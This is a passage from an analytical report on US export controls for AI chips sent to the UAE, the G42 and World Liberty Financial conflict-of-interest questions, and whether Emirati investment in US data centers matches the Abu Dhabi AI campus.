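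BIS defended the rule by citing the UAE's commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of American technology, and noted that BIS keeps an export control officer in the country. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, said the change would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). BIS also kept an important safeguard. Part 744 of the export rules, which restricts exports based on who the buyer is and how they will use the goods, still applies to countries on the list. In July, though, Part 744 had no general restriction on remote access.

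The November 2026 rule added a license requirement for exporters that know advanced chips will go to a data center, "wherever located", that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center also needs a license if it starts to serve such customers on that scale after the chips arrive. Data centers already doing so had 90 days from 19 November to get a license. Because BIS put the restriction in Part 744, it applies to G42 and Core42 despite their place on the list.

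According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the size of the numbers it handles. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, or far fewer GB300s. The limit covers linked data centers as a group, so G42 could not avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them.

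The charge about China was therefore a good one for about four months, and the new rule answers most of it. Chinese companies can still rent computing below the threshold or use it for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Enforcement also depends heavily on data centers checking who their customers are and who owns them. The November rule does not replace the security and reporting conditions of G42's earlier license, so the objection about oversight still stands. (In the same rule, BIS formally removed a Biden-era export control on model weights, which it had never enforced.)

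### The World Liberty Financial stake

Some critics suspect that the UAE obtained its chips partly through payments to President Trump's family. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay about $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, the Wall Street Journal reported a year later. According to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, led by Elizabeth Warren, Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front. The family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, reportedly received at least $31 million.

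The company also has direct links to G42. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board after the investment. The senators' staff list ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE, including the November 2025 chip approval, and say these raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Their evidence, mainly the order of events and the overlap of people, shows a serious conflict of interest but does not show that the money bought the chips. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

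When Democrats raised the stake at the February hearing, Helberg rejected the assumption that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China.

Helberg's argument fits the November 2025 approval fairly well, because the Commerce Department cleared chips for Humain, a Saudi AI company, at the same time. It fits the July rule less well, because that rule came after he spoke and treated the UAE better than Saudi Arabia or Israel. The UAE's help in the war with Iran, which is the reason BIS gave, could explain the difference. Even if that reason is real, the family's interests could also have counted. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, so they can subpoena records of these decisions before G42's approval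 expires.

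## Whether the UAE has matched the campus with US data centers

Emirati companies and funds have put money into American data centers, but published figures do not show that they have matched the Abu Dhabi campus. The best-documented case is a 60 MW site in New York State, which G42's subsidiary Core42 leased before the UAE made its promise. It is unclear how much capacity the UAE can claim from the larger deals.

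### The $1.4 trillion pledge

In March 2025, two months before the presidents unveiled the campus, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. According to the White House, the pledge covers AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy, quantum computing, biotechnology and manufacturing. Spread evenly, that is $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of the UAE's annual GDP, which Fortune (2025) puts at about $540 billion. The UAE's sovereign wealth funds could pay for much of this by moving assets they already hold. The Circuit's *UAE expands U.S. investments amid disruptions from Iran war* (2026) describes the $1.4 trillion as "planned and existing investments", so some of the money may have been in the United States before the pledge.

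The White House presented the AI agreement as supporting this pledge, so UAE investment in American data centers presumably counts toward both promises. But most of what counts toward the $1.4 trillion is unrelated to data centers. In March 2026, for example, a unit of International Holding Company, another Abu Dhabi group that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, agreed to pay about $2.25 billion for a company with stakes in American gas pipelines. Emirates Global Aluminium is planning a $4 billion smelter in Oklahoma.

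According to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* (2026), the UAE plans to expand its American energy investments from $85 billion to about $440 billion by 2035. That increase equals about a quarter of the $1.4 trillion pledge. The UAE could therefore make substantial progress on the larger pledge without matching any of the Abu Dhabi campus's capacity in the US.

### Chip licenses as leverage

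In early October 2025, nearly five months after the deal, the Wall Street Journal reported that the chip deal had stalled. According to a summary in investingLive's *Nvidia’s U.A.E. chip deal stalls over U.S. investment demands and China concerns* (2025), the Emirati investments had "yet to materialize", and Lutnick insisted that the UAE finalize them before he approved chip exports. The delay frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the White House's AI czar, David Sacks.

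About a week later, Bloomberg reported that BIS had issued the first licenses under the deal. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American companies with facilities in the UAE, and none for G42. A US official told Bloomberg that the licenses came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). The official would not give the value of the chips or of the investment. Bloomberg added that the timing of further licenses would depend partly on how the UAE's plans developed.

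G42 received its Commerce Department approval in November. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) lists "UAE investments in U.S. data centers" first among the UAE's contributions to the partnership. Lutnick's pressure therefore seems to have produced plans, though nobody outside the two governments can check what they contained.

Washington has less of this leverage now. Since July 2026, G42 has been able to import chips without a license, so the Commerce Department can no longer delay individual licenses until the UAE pays. It could still delay renewing G42's approval, which expires in April 2027, for the same purpose.

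Bloomberg also reported that, under the deal, the UAE will match the chip shipments it receives with investment "on a dollar-for-dollar basis". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report* similarly describes up to a billion dollars of investment in return for approval to buy a billion dollars' worth of chips. Middle East AI News' *Core42 expands US AI compute with 42MW Buffalo expansion* reports instead that the UAE invests a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it puts into Middle Eastern data centers built on American technology.

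These two versions differ in what the UAE has to match. Bloomberg's version counts chips, probably including those that American companies ship to the UAE, because Oracle got its licenses only after the UAE had made its plans. The other version counts whole data centers, but only the UAE's own spending on them.

The White House's measure is whether the American data centers are as large and as powerful as the Emirati ones, which can give a different result from the dollar-for-dollar condition Bloomberg reported. Suppose the UAE receives $5 billion worth of chips. Spending $5 billion on gas pipelines might meet Bloomberg's version, since the report doesn't limit the investment to data centers, but it would count for nothing by the White House's measure. The UAE could also spend the $5 billion on American data center buildings and leave their tenants to buy the chips. Chips usually make up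 most of the cost of an AI data center, so those buildings could hold far more chips than the UAE had received, and the UAE would have more than matched the megawatts while spending only the matching $5 billion.

### American data centers with Emirati money

Core42 rents space at its New York site, Lake Mariner, from an American company, TeraWulf. Core42 has announced an expansion of the site from 18 MW to 60 MW. An independent estimate, Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* (2026), puts the capacity at 58 MW and the cost at $2.2 billion, and lists Core42 as the owner of the chips. The arrangement is the reverse of Microsoft's probable one with Khazna in the UAE, because here the landlord is American and an Emirati company runs its own machines.

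It is unclear how soon Core42 began using the new capacity. Epoch AI dates the opening of the second, larger building to the end of March, but a drone video from 8 May showed no movement in its cooling fans. Epoch AI classed both buildings as operational based on satellite images from July.

A bigger problem for the match is that the UAE appears to have arranged the 60 MW before the promise. Core42 signed leases for more than 70 MW at Lake Mariner in December 2024, according to UAE Preferred's *Core42 Secures 70 MW of US Data Center Capacity* (2024), and these appear to include the 60 MW. The White House's wording does not exclude earlier deals. But if the UAE can match the campus with data centers it had already arranged, the promise got the United States little it would not have had anyway. The leases also let Core42 add another 135 MW, and using that option would be a better sign of new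 investment.

Core42 also has US sites in Dallas, Minneapolis, and the California cities of Sunnyvale and Stockton. Some of these house supercomputers it developed with the chip company Cerebras. The Minneapolis site includes a 20 MW data center in a converted office building. Core42 gave no capacities for the other sites in its announcement.

MGX, the Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has made much larger deals. In January 2025 it became an initial equity investor in Stargate, OpenAI's US data center program. That investment also predated the promise, although Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* reports that the May 2025 framework included Emirati commitments to invest in the American Stargate. After the framework, MGX joined a group led by the US investment firm BlackRock that bought all of Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion. Semafor described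 the company as acquired by June 2026.

The Aligned deal is the hardest to count. It may well give the UAE a claim to more capacity than Core42 has in the US, but that depends on MGX's share of the purchase and on how many of Aligned's data centers are running. The purchase also transfers existing data centers, and only the new owners' spending on further construction adds to American capacity.

Public figures set an upper limit on the stake that Mubadala Capital, part of another Abu Dhabi state investor, bought in the data center start-up Crusoe. Mubadala Capital and the American firm Valor Equity Partners led a $1.375 billion funding round that valued Crusoe at more than $10 billion. If Mubadala Capital had supplied all of the money, it would have bought less than 14% of the company, and its actual stake from the round must be smaller because other investors took part.

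The UAE has also put money into power, which American data centers badly need. On 21 March 2025, the Abu Dhabi fund ADQ and the American firm Energy Capital Partners announced that they would invest $25 billion in energy infrastructure and data centers, mainly in the United States, according to Arabian Business. Strictly, only the money that goes into data centers could count toward the match. But if ADQ built a power plant to supply a particular data center, the UAE would have a reasonable case for counting some of that capacity.

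| Investment | Agreed | UAE share | Capacity | State of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core42 at Lake Mariner | December 2024, before the promise | Core42 owns the chips and rents the buildings | 60 MW | Largely spent |
| MGX in the American Stargate | January 2025, before the promise | Unclear | Unclear | Committed; amount spent unclear |
| ADQ and Energy Capital Partners | March 2025, before the promise | Unclear | Unclear | $25 billion announced |
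| MGX in Aligned | After the promise | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently spent |
| Mubadala Capital in Crusoe | After the promise | Less than 14% from this round | Unclear | Apparently spent |
| Core42 in Minneapolis | Unclear | Unclear | 20 MW | Unclear |

### Whole sites or shares

Whether the UAE has kept its promise can depend on how a partial stake is counted. In the earlier hypothetical, an Emirati fund owns 10% of a 1,000 MW American site while 200 MW is running in Abu Dhabi. Counting the whole site gives five times the capacity needed, but counting only the fund's 100 MW share gives half, and the fund would have to double its stake to meet the promise.

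The White House's wording slightly favors counting the whole site, because it applies the size requirement to the data centers the UAE invests in rather than to the UAE's stake. A project can also depend on a minority investor's money to get built. But if whole sites count, the UAE could keep the promise by buying a single share in a big enough site, and if Saudi Arabia had made the same promise, both countries could claim the same site in full. Counting only the UAE's share makes more sense if the purpose is for Emirati money to add as much capacity in the United States as the UAE gets at home.

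The largest figure on the Emirati side comes from a dinner in Washington on 1 June 2026, where speakers said that the UAE and its partners had "collectively committed to construct 5.7 GW" of new computing capacity in the United States. The speakers included Core42's chief executive and MGX's strategy chief, according to *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* (2026), an account by the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, which hosted the dinner. The account does not list the projects or give their completion dates or the UAE's share.

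If all 5.7 GW counts as the UAE's, it would exceed the 5 GW campus. If only the UAE's share counts, the UAE would have to hold almost 90% of the 5.7 GW to match the campus, about 18% to match the 1 GW of Stargate UAE, or 3.5% to match only the first 200 MW. The partners probably include some very large American investors, so a 90% share seems out of reach, but 3.5% seems possible. These are comparisons between plans, because the 5.7 GW is a commitment to build.

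If only running data centers count, the UAE may be keeping its promise for now, but perhaps only because the campus has nothing running yet. G42 had not announced any running capacity there by early December 2026, so Core42's 60 MW in New York would be more than enough. It would not be enough once the campus's first 200 MW opens, even with the 20 MW in Minneapolis. If the promise also covers the UAE's older data centers, the combined 80 MW in the US is less than a quarter of the 360 MW that Khazna alone was already operating in 2025.

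### Official claims of progress

Officials of both governments say the investments are going well, but they measure them in dollars, and their figures are hard to reconcile. In April 2026 the US State Department said that UAE entities were "already deploying significant capital", a phrase that could describe Core42's $2.2 billion site alone or a program a hundred times larger.

In June Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, met Lutnick in Washington, where they reviewed a progress report that showed the UAE "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets", according to the Emirati press release in UAE Preferred's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). The release omits the targets and the amount invested. It includes a capacity for the Abu Dhabi campus (5 GW, with 500 MW due by the end of the year) but not for the American data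 centers.

In a May 2026 report, the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, a private group that promotes trade between the two countries, counted more than $100 billion in "investments, purchases, and deals" that the two sides had announced since Trump's visit. Its list of key deals includes $65.5 billion in Boeing orders from three Emirati airlines and a $60 billion oil and gas project in the UAE. Two weeks later, in its account of the June dinner, the council cited that report as finding that the UAE had "already invested over $100B in the U.S." Aircraft orders help American industry, but they are not investments in the United States, let alone in data centers. Even at face value, $100 billion is less than the $140 billion a year that an even pace would require, so the UAE's first-year target was presumably less than a tenth of the pledge.

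The largest figure is in the July 2026 export rule in the Federal Register, where BIS valued the UAE's foreign direct investment in the United States at "over $1 trillion". That is almost thirty times the White House's figure of $35 billion for 2023. Direct investment normally means a stake of at least 10% in a business, and no published list of deals comes close to explaining such a rise in three years. BIS may have counted everything Emirati investors own in the United States, including small shareholdings and bonds, or it may have added money that the UAE had only pledged. *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that the UAE was still promoting $1 trillion in US investments at a forum in New York in November. If that trillion is mostly older holdings, and if the $1.4 trillion pledge includes "existing" investments, the pledge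 could contain as little as $400 billion in new money.

On 19 October Al Otaiba wrote to the Business Council that the UAE was ahead of its first-year targets and that its spending and investment ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. According to EconoTimes' report on the letter, he listed projects with dollar figures but did not disclose the targets or show how the projects added up to that total. In February, the UAE Embassy's *UAE Remains Top US Export Market in Middle East* had also put 39 major deals of 2025 at hundreds of billions of dollars. The deals were "between UAE and US companies", so they may include American spending in the UAE. The embassy's page about the AI partnership also puts Emirati investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars, but that figure is for "both countries" together, which would include the Abu Dhabi campus that the American data centers are supposed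 to match.

Neither government appears to have published a tally of matched capacity, in megawatts or in chips. The closest figure, 5.7 GW, comes from a trade group's summary of a private dinner. The progress report that Lutnick and Al Mubarak reviewed might contain a proper count, but it would settle the matter only if it listed each US data center's capacity, opening date and Emirati stake.
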